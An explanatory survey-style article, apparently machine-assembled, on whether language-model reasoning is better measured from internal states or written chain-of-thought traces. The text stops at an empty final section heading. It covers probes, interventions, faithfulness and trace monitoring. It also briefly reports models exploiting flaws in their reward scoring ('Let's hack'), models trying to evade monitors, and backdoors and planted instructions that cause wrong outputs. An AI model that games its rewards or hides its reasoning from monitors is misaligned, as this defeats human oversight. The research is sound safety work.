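# Measuring Language-Model Reasoning from Internal States or from Written Traces

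## What a language model computes and what it writes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Many current models write out some working before they answer a question. This text, called the written trace or chain of thought, reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. At every step, the network also computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, which researchers with access to the model can save and analyse. People who want to measure how a model reasons can start from either the trace or the internal states, and they disagree about which to trust. Some researchers credit much of the benefit of written reasoning to the extra computation that comes with it, whatever form that computation takes.

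### From tokens to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models split text differently. For example, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token after a given layer is an internal state, also called a hidden state or activation.

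Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same position and from earlier ones, never from later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the state at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the state they receive. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, one layer does roughly this:

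*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), then *h*(next) = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here *h* stands for the states that enter the layer. Each layer adds its output to these states, so the output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

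One run through all the layers, a forward pass, yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. The new pass has only two things to work with: the model's fixed weights and the text so far. (In practice the software stores the states of earlier tokens to save time, but recomputing them would give the same numbers.)

This loop matters for reasoning because the number of layers is fixed. Suppose a model with 28 layers computes an intermediate result in layer 20. Later positions can access the result through attention, but only from layer 21 onwards. To use the result in all 28 layers, the model has to write it down so that it enters the first layer as an input token. Writing therefore extends the model's serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

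### One problem in both records

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, thousands of problems of the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", with three worked examples to set the format. In its written trace for this problem, the model restates both equations, writes B = 5, returns to the first equation, substitutes to get A = 1 + 5, and writes A = 6. A reader who has only the text sees the model solve for B and then A, with no step missing.

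Kudo and colleagues examined the internal states with linear probes, small classifiers that learn to predict something from those states. A linear probe computes *Wh* + *b*, a weighted sum of the state's numbers plus a constant for each possible digit, and picks the digit with the highest total. The team trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set. Before the trace began, the best probes recovered B in 50.5% of the test problems and A in 17.9%. During the trace, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%, and accuracy climbed a few tokens before each number appeared in the text. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the model works out both values as it writes, which would mean that the internal states and the written trace agree.

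The 50.5% complicates this, though, because it means that something related to B can be read from the model's states before it writes anything. This need not be the finished sum, 5, since the question contains the 2 and the 3, and a probe can score well by detecting traces of them. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, repeated the probe test on the same model and got 64%, but could not establish whether the states already held the sum or only copies and mixtures of its inputs.

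If a model has to answer at once, it doesn't write down intermediate values. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate value, 9, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 11. They looked for this value with the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to a state from an intermediate layer and ranks vocabulary tokens by how closely they match that state. The intermediate value ranked first at some layer in 2,799 (63.6%) of the 4,401 problems that the model answered correctly. A few of these matches may only repeat a number from the prompt, since the operands ranged from 1 to 9 and a product such as 3 × 1 equals one of its operands.

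Far larger models show similar results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek V3 carried out a chain of calculations over meaningless filler tokens, the unwritten middle value was among the top two decoded numbers in 82.1% of 1,824 examples. The lens's rankings don't always reflect what the model uses. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never rank high.

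### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, the score depends mostly on whether the final answer is right. A trace that leads to a right answer therefore scores well whether or not it describes the computation that produced the answer.

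A model's written reasoning looks like someone thinking on paper, with false starts, second thoughts and sudden realisations. This is unsurprising, because the model first learned to write from human text, including worked solutions, and reinforcement learning builds on those habits. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Theater* that people who read a trace for information treat it as the words of a cooperative speaker, although training has optimised these models for communication only indirectly, if at all.

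These traces are much longer than the one in the arithmetic example, and studying them requires different methods. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict, at any point in a trace, which of four multiple-choice answers DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would give.

They first used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the tokens' states using those weights, and predicts the answer from the result. A linear probe on a single token did barely better than chance here, since no one token reliably carries the answer through a long trace.

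Forced answering needs no trained classifier. The experimenters cut the trace short, insert a prompt for the final answer, and measure the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D. The model does a little more computation after the cut, so the result shows what it can answer from that point, which may be more than any earlier state contained.

The remaining method uses only the text. A second language model, called a monitor, reads the question and the trace so far and identifies the answer the trace has reached. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and let it reply "N/A" so that it would be less likely to solve the question itself.

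### Interventions

Probes and lenses show that information can be decoded from a model's internal states, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, experimenters usually intervene on a written step or an internal state and check whether the answer changes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small model to write out long multiplication, then altered single digits in its traces. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry implies. Here the written digit worked like a variable in a program, but in a multiplication by 1, the model ignored the altered carry and copied the other number.

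One way to intervene on a model's internal states is ablation, which removes part of them. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero. When they did this to the first layer, Llama 3.2-3B got 95.7% of the problems it had previously answered correctly wrong. Removing a layer's entire attention output shows that the model depends on the layer, but reveals little about what the layer does. A more targeted ablation removes only the part of a state *h* along a probe's direction *w*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

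Even a fine-grained intervention needs a matched control, a comparison that disturbs the model by the same amount without making the change under test. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) flattened a direction associated with spotting a vulnerability while a DeepSeek model judged whether pieces of code were secure. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Flattening random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases, so a good part of the raw effect came from the disturbance itself.

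Patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter takes the state at "Tower" from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and puts it at the same layer of the Colosseum run. The completion becomes "Paris", so the copied state contained enough information to change the city.

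Steering adds a direction that represents a concept to a model's internal activations, at a strength the experimenter chooses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined steering with suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it continued with "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an internal representation of Texas, a word that does not appear in the text. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

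### Faithful, plausible, complete, monitorable

People judge written traces on several grounds that are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the basic distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because people will act on it.

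A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible without being faithful to its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model.

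One example of a faithful trace is the same model's working on a problem that involves the square root of 0.64. The written working used the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found internal features for that step. Li and colleagues consider a written step faithful only if the internal states encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. A matching feature is evidence that the content is encoded, but testing whether the encoding affects the output requires an intervention.

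A written trace is complete, in one sense, if it contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same output. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this coverage and have a language model grade it from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 98% of the maximum on hard problems that it solved, but in some cases its trace lacked most of the required calculations. Such a trace is incomplete even if every sentence in it is accurate. A full textbook derivation would earn a 4 even if the network had reached its answer another way. A stricter definition would require the trace to name everything that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt, and traces often omit such influences.

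Monitorability depends on the observer as well as the trace. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable by a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge a DeepSeek model's security analyses, and gave the jury the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Over the whole test, the jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.53 for always guessing the most common verdict. The jury could not use the evidence it was given, though two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately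 well.

### Which record is the measurement?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, names three candidates for what reasoning research should study: the written text, the latent trajectory (the path of task-relevant internal states across layers and tokens), and the amount of serial computation, regardless of its form. In most experiments all three change together. A model that writes more also computes more and passes through different states, so a better score does not show which of the three caused the improvement.

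Researchers also have no independent account of how a model reached its answer, so they cannot check a probe or a trace the way an engineer checks a new thermometer against one known to be accurate. Emmons and colleagues say that faithfulness cannot be measured directly because no one can yet fully interpret a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers use proxies instead, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting verdicts can vary across tasks and models. A probe and a trace can be checked against each other, but the check is valid only if the one used as the standard is accurate, which for a trace means faithful. Even in the problem with A and B, the experimenters knew that B had to be 5 but not how or when the network arrived at it. It is therefore unclear which record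 should count as the measurement of a model's reasoning, or how anyone would know that it was right.

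## The case for measuring reasoning from internal states

Anything that influenced a model's answer, including a hint or bias the model never mentions, had to act through the network's internal states. A full record of those states would therefore include everything that affected the answer, although nobody can yet read such a record in full. Wang concludes from such evidence that researchers should study internal states by default and treat the written trace as the reasoning itself only where someone has shown that the answer depends on the trace.

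### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Wang's three candidates are S, the meaning of the written trace; Z, the latent trajectory; and B, extra serial computation in any form, such as a longer output or a search. Wang limits Z to states that carry intermediate commitments relevant to the task, since much of a network's activity may have nothing to do with the problem. These states may be spread over many layers and tokens, and may be impossible to put fully into words. Each candidate has its own hypothesis, with H0 as the null.

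| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The latent trajectory, Z. The trace sometimes reports it and sometimes alters it. | Commitments often form before the text mentions them, or without any text. Changing internal states changes the reasoning even when the trace is incomplete or unfaithful. |
| H2 | The written trace, S. | Editing written steps has the strongest effect on answers, and commitment to an answer keeps pace with the text. |
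| H0 | Extra serial computation, B, in whatever form. | Equal amounts of extra computation produce most of the gain in any format, so meaningful text is often replaceable. |

Written steps could raise a model's score under all three hypotheses, so a higher score doesn't show which one is right. Wang counts a result as decisive only if the hypotheses predict different outcomes and the experimenters matched the amount of computation or accounted for it. In reading the literature, he gives the most weight to interventions with matched computation and treats results from probes alone as suggestive.

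Some evidence for H1's rivals also fits H1. Under H1, extra computation gives the latent trajectory room to develop, so a gain from more computation fits H1 as well as H0. Wang objects that H0 explains too much, because anyone can redescribe an improvement after the fact as "more budget helped". H1 is open to the same objection, since every written token comes from internal states and a determined defender could credit any success to them. Wang guards against this by defining Z narrowly and stating what would count against H1.

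H1 would stop being the default if well-controlled experiments repeatedly found that editing the meaning of a trace has more effect than a matched change to internal states, or if extra computation alone recovered the gains that researchers now credit to internal states. Even without such results, Wang expects exceptions. The text may be the better explanation when a program executes the model's written plan, and the amount of computation may be when success depends mostly on search. Wang's own experiments fit this pattern, with internal methods ahead only on ordinary problems.

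### What internal states contain

Part of Wang's case is that written traces are often incomplete or unfaithful, so the text cannot account for every answer. This is evidence against H2 but not against H0, so H1 still needs positive evidence from the internal states.

Some of this evidence predates reasoning models. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that linear probes on the internal states of two early language models, BART and T5, could recover the current properties and relations of people and objects in a story. Editing those states predictably changed the text the models generated.

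Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, went further and extracted whole statements. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method first reads the two names and two jobs separately from the model's internal states at each token. It then matches each name to a job using a binding subspace, a set of directions along which the states of "Greg" and "nurse" are similar while those of "Greg" and "physicist" are not. The output is a pair of logical propositions, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The researchers developed the probes on simple English templates with a fixed list of possible properties, and the probes still worked when they rewrote the inputs as short stories or translated them into Spanish.

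Wang relies on a result from Feng and colleagues about models that give wrong answers about what they have just read. The researchers induced these errors with instructions planted in the input, a backdoor (a trigger that makes a model misbehave), and questions that elicit gender bias. In all three settings, the decoded propositions still matched the input. A monitor that read the propositions would therefore have had the correct facts even when the model's output was wrong.

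Feng and colleagues call these propositions faithful, meaning accurate about the input. Propositions can be accurate in this sense without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. This happened when the model's answer contradicted the decoded propositions, since those propositions cannot have determined the answer. These cases make the probes attractive for monitoring, but they are weak evidence that the decoded states carry the reasoning. Wang rates the study as only suggestive support for H1 because it includes no causal intervention.

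Later work complicates the view that internal states hold an accurate record. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), probes on internal states could usually predict whether a model would pick a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Except in one model, which made too few errors to train the probes on, only probes on the earliest layers did badly. Internal states can therefore hold a bias as well as the facts that contradict it, and what a monitor finds depends on what its designers trained it to look for.

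The facts of a situation may also be spread across the states at many tokens, so a probe may have to combine them, as Feng and colleagues did with Greg and Laura. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it processed text about objects moving in and out of boxes. The states at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

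### Evidence from changing internal states

Wang's strongest evidence comes from interventions. Researchers have improved accuracy by steering a few internal features without asking the model to reason in writing, and in larger models the gains approached those of a written trace. Others have trained models to do intermediate steps without text. The best-known example is Coconut, a 2024 method that feeds an internal state back into the network as its next input, in place of a written token. It beat written traces on problems where it helps to explore several paths. Wang grades this evidence as medium because feeding states back also adds computation.

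In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut against controls, using GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. One control kept Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back states with learned placeholder tokens. It scored 95.4% on a task that involves following links through a graph, compared with 98.0% for Coconut. Earlier researchers had found that probability in Coconut gradually concentrates on the nodes that lead to the target, and interpreted this as a breadth-first search. The control showed the same pattern without feeding back states.

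Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps at test time. Coconut's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task and from 35.7% to 7.7% on grade-school arithmetic. H1 predicts a drop like the one on arithmetic, although removing the steps also removes computation. On the graph task, the model did almost as well without the steps, even though researchers had found a readable and plausible search pattern in them.

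### A score for how late predictions settle

Probes need labelled examples of whatever they are meant to detect. Several groups have proposed scores that need no training and reduce the internal states of a whole trace to one number. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. DTR is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until the last layers. They assume that the later a token's prediction settles, the more effort the token took.

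To calculate it, they apply the unembedding step to the state after every layer, as the logit lens does. Each layer *l* then has its own probability distribution over the vocabulary:

*p*(*l*) = softmax(*W h*(*l*))

They compare each distribution with the one after the last layer, *L*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*l*) = Ent((*p*(*L*) + *p*(*l*)) / 2) − ½ Ent(*p*(*L*)) − ½ Ent(*p*(*l*))

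Ent is entropy, which is high when a distribution spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed upper limit. A token settles at the first layer where *D* is no greater than a threshold *g*. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer lies in the final stretch of the network, which begins at a fraction *ρ* of its depth:

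DTR = (tokens that settle at layer ⌈*ρL*⌉ or later) / (all tokens in the trace)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Chen and colleagues set *g* to 0.5 and *ρ* to 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so its deep-thinking tokens are those that settle in layers 31 to 36.

In this example, a ten-layer model writes four tokens, and the table gives invented values for the distance *D* after each layer. With *ρ* at 0.85, only layers 9 and 10 count as deep.

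| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 3 |
| total | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 6 |
| is | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0 | 9 |

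Only "13" settles late enough to count, so the ratio is 1/4, or 0.25. The distance for "is" falls below 0.5 at layer 4, rises again, and stays below 0.5 only from layer 9. Chen and colleagues use the smallest distance reached up to each layer, so "is" settles at layer 4. If they required the distance to stay below the threshold, "is" would settle at layer 9 and the ratio would double.

Real traces show some of the expected pattern. In an answer by GPT-OSS-120B to a science question, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in shallow layers, while tokens after an operator or equals sign settled late. The number 13 took many layers to settle when it first appeared and fewer when the model repeated it, which is consistent with the model working it out once and then copying it.

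But late settling may be normal. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a token settles at the layer from which its top-ranked prediction no longer changes. By that rule, most tokens settled late in most of the six base and reasoning models examined. If nearly every token settles late, depth alone can't distinguish the ones that took special effort.

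Chen and colleagues tested their ratio on eight configurations of four reasoning models, using three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five groups by their ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of configuration and benchmark. The correlation for trace length averaged −0.594, so longer traces tended to be wrong more often. The correlation for the best measure based on the model's confidence in its output averaged 0.605.

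Each of these correlations uses only five group averages, which smooth out most of the variation between individual answers. The opposite signs also exaggerate the gap between the deep-thinking ratio and trace length. Long traces tend to be wrong, so one can predict accuracy by preferring short ones. That rule correlates with accuracy at 0.594 and did better than the deep-thinking ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations.

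### Scores for movement from token to token

The deep-thinking ratio treats each token separately. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far internal states move between one token and the next. Their score is called StALT, for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. It combines the change at a given layer since the previous token with the change at a given token since the previous layer:

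Δtime(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t*−1, *l*)‖

Δlayer(*t*, *l*) = ‖*h*(*t*, *l*) − *h*(*t*, *l*−1)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. At each token, the layers where the state changes most get the most weight:

*w*(*t*, *l*) = exp(Δlayer(*t*, *l*)/*τ*) / Σ*k* exp(Δlayer(*t*, *k*)/*τ*)

StALT is the weighted movement Σ*l* *w*(*t*, *l*) Δtime(*t*, *l*), averaged over all tokens after the first. As an invented example, suppose a network has two layers and *τ* = 1. The state changes by 2 in the lower layer and 5 in the upper one, so their weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. If the states have moved by 10 and 4 since the previous token, that token contributes about 4.3, most of it from the upper layer even though the lower layer moved more.

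In practice, the weighting often puts nearly all the weight on one layer. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, StALT predicted correctness equally well, to four decimal places, when Furuya and Tanimura gave all the weight to the layer with the largest change.

Furuya and Tanimura report predictive power as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Across five reasoning models and five sets of questions, StALT averages 0.69, and a preference for shorter traces averages 0.72. StALT does slightly better on the three Qwen3 models, the family in which they first noticed the pattern. On the other two models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, the shorter-trace rule does better on every set. However, StALT captures more than length, because on Qwen3-4B it still separated right from wrong answers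 among traces of similar length.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, describe the course of a trace instead of averaging over it. They split the trace into sentences, take the internal state at the end of each one from a single layer, and compress it into a shorter vector *z*. The network that does the compression learns to put neighbouring sentences close together and distant ones far apart. Harrasse and colleagues then fit a statistical model in which every sentence belongs to one of several regimes, and each regime *s* has its own rule for the step to the next sentence:

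*z*(*t*+1) = *A*ₛ *z*(*t*) + *b*ₛ + noise

A grid of probabilities describes how likely the trace is to stay in its current regime or move to each of the others. The paper calls these regimes latent policy states. To see what training for reasoning changes, it fits this statistical model to four base language models and their reasoning counterparts. In the table, the effective number of regimes accounts for how often each one occurs, and transition structure measures how far the moves between regimes are from uniformly random.

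| Model pair (base → reasoning) | Effective number of regimes | Probability of staying | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in the Llama pair and somewhat in the largest pair. Harrasse and colleagues put more emphasis on transition structure, which rose in all four pairs. But a trace that mostly stays in its current regime is already far from random switching, especially when there are many regimes. Subtracting the reciprocal of the effective number of regimes from the probability of staying gives all eight values in the last column to within 0.02. The rise therefore seems to reflect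 longer stays or more regimes, and is little evidence that reasoning models move between regimes in a more orderly sequence.

### Do the scores measure reasoning or predict correctness?

Researchers usually validate these scores by showing that they predict correct answers, although effort and correctness often diverge. People take longer over hard questions and still get more of them wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues in which the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated with human response times across seven reasoning tasks. By that standard, trace length is a reasonable measure of effort, even though long traces tend to be wrong. A score that predicts accuracy well may therefore be a poor measure of how much reasoning took place.

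The deep-thinking ratio has this problem. When Chen and colleagues switched GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning setting, its accuracy rose and its ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each one needs less revision in the late layers, and they warn against comparing ratios across models or settings. The ratio can also rank two attempts differently from the total number of deep-thinking tokens. In an example from their appendix, GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry problem once correctly, in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and once incorrectly, in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The incorrect attempt contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If each deep-thinking token counts as one unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the incorrect attempt.

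Chen and colleagues also use the ratio to decide which attempts are worth finishing. They start 48 answers to a problem, keep the half with the highest ratios and take a majority vote. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached 94.7% when they calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens and 94.0% when they used whole traces. Scoring attempts this early is a useful way to save computation, but the score can't measure the reasoning that led to the answer, because 50 tokens is less than 1% of the average trace, which was about 6,400 tokens long.

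The result also depends on the distance measure. For the same model on the same problems, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 using the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to numerical instability in the second measure. They may be right, but they chose Jensen–Shannon partly because it correlated better with accuracy, so that correlation is weaker evidence that the ratio measures effort.

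Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT more directly by changing how much reasoning Qwen3-4B needed to do. When they put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt, accuracy rose with the amount supplied, while StALT fell among both correct and incorrect answers. When they trained the model on solutions to the test problems, accuracy rose slightly and StALT steadily declined. A score that only predicted correctness should have risen in both experiments. These results fit the idea that StALT tracks how much reasoning the model still has to do, but giving the model a solution also changes the text it writes, which affects its internal states too.

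Another of their tests gave mixed results. On mathematics problems, StALT rose when they turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before it answers. On GPQA-Diamond it fell, even though accuracy improved substantially and the output nearly tripled in length. Furuya and Tanimura think recalling facts and comparing options dilutes the average. If so, a low score could result from little reasoning or from a lot of reasoning mixed with recall.

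The regimes passed one check that wasn't applied to either of the other scores. Harrasse and colleagues repeated their comparison using only problems that both the base model and its reasoning counterpart had solved, and the differences remained, so correctness doesn't explain them. When they shuffled the order of the sentences, the regimes became much less persistent and no longer predicted the next state, so the pattern depends on the order of the trace. It could still be a pattern in the writing, because reasoning models produce different kinds of sentences from base models, and the regimes line up with stages of reasoning that a language model assigned by reading the text. Running both models over identical traces would help separate a change in computation from a change in style.

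One of the tests that Harrasse and colleagues describe as causal does not change the language model. They shuffled the regime labels and found that their statistical model predicted the next internal state less well. This shows that the regimes differ, but not whether the language model relies on them. In a more direct test, they nudged a base model's internal states towards the transitions typical of its reasoning counterpart, and the base model did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. Wang asks for this kind of intervention. However, a disturbance cannot lower the score on problems that a model always fails, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of random nudges of the same size on the same problems.

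## The case for measuring reasoning from written traces

When a task takes many steps in a row, a model can't finish it in one forward pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and an observer can read them too. This is the main argument of researchers who favour written traces, and it doesn't require the text to record everything that happens inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sets out this argument.

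### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which a result from a late layer can reach the earlier layers only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of dependent steps must go through the text at some point. If a model has 28 layers and each step takes one layer, a calculation with 100 dependent steps needs at least four passes, and the result so far has to go through the text at least three times. If some steps take several layers, the model has to write more often.

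The text therefore serves as working memory, where the model stores results it needs later. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, but Korbak and colleagues think they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use their traces much as people use language. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that transformers must use the trace as working memory on hard enough tasks and that people can understand it by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the claim that people can understand the trace is an observation about current models, and different training could make it false.

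Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in reinforcement learning that rewards only results, because it puts little direct pressure on the trace to look good. Developers train a model's final outputs to look helpful and harmless, so the trace may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models have written "Let's hack" in their traces while exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train them.

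The argument shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. The rest can stay in the internal states, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could look harmless while omitting the reasoning that matters. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A model that can do more within a single pass also has less need to write. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes traces as a powerful but fragile tool for oversight in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

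### Traces that the model needs

Models also write out reasoning on tasks they could do without it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. These traces offer much weaker assurance, because a model could drop or change the text and still get the answer right. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of reading traces so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

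An earlier 2025 paper led by Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind tested the necessity argument with models that were trying to evade monitors. Current models struggled to do so when the task was hard enough to require a written trace. Emmons and colleagues relied on this result when they designed their coverage score and a legibility score, which measures whether a person can follow the text. They graded only correct answers to hard problems, on the grounds that a model that solves such a problem must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere. Across five reasoning models, average legibility was at least 97% of the maximum and average coverage at least 95%.

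High scores on hard problems don't show that the models needed their traces. A question can be hard because it depends on an obscure fact, which a model either recalls or doesn't. A more direct check would be whether the same model fails when it has to answer without writing a trace first.

Another approach is to put an error in the trace and see whether it changes the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved in three or more written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having propagated. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, this happened in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The model's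 ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed altered steps more often on the sets where it was less accurate.

The sets differed in the type of change as well as in difficulty. Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operators in the mathematics problems and inserted false claims or faulty logic in the others, so they also tested the missing combinations of difficulty and type of change. Verbal changes to the grade-school problems propagated in 6.5% of cases, while numerical changes to BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic propagated in 64.5%. They conclude that difficulty accounts for nearly all of the variation they could explain. But the type of change seems to matter on hard tasks, since verbal changes to the same multistep arithmetic propagated in at most 24.2% of cases.

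These results support the idea that models depend more on their traces as tasks get harder, but the dependence isn't always the kind that Korbak and colleagues describe. Among the multiple-choice subjects, errors propagated most often on "global facts" (53.7%), where questions depend more on recall than on long chains of steps. When a model has low confidence in a fact, a confident statement in its trace may influence the answer without serving as working memory for a calculation.

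A model that recovers from an altered step may still have used its trace. It still had the question and the earlier steps, so it could redo the altered step and rely on the rest. Jia and Mu also tested a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. It propagated fewer errors, which they attribute to the model checking its own work. If a model does that checking in writing, the text still contributes to the answer.

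*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can be useful to a model without being a sound argument for its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that even when the trace appears to contribute to the answer, the model may also have used unwritten reasoning. A trace that the model needs to reach its answer is therefore evidence about part of the computation.

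### Answers computed from the trace

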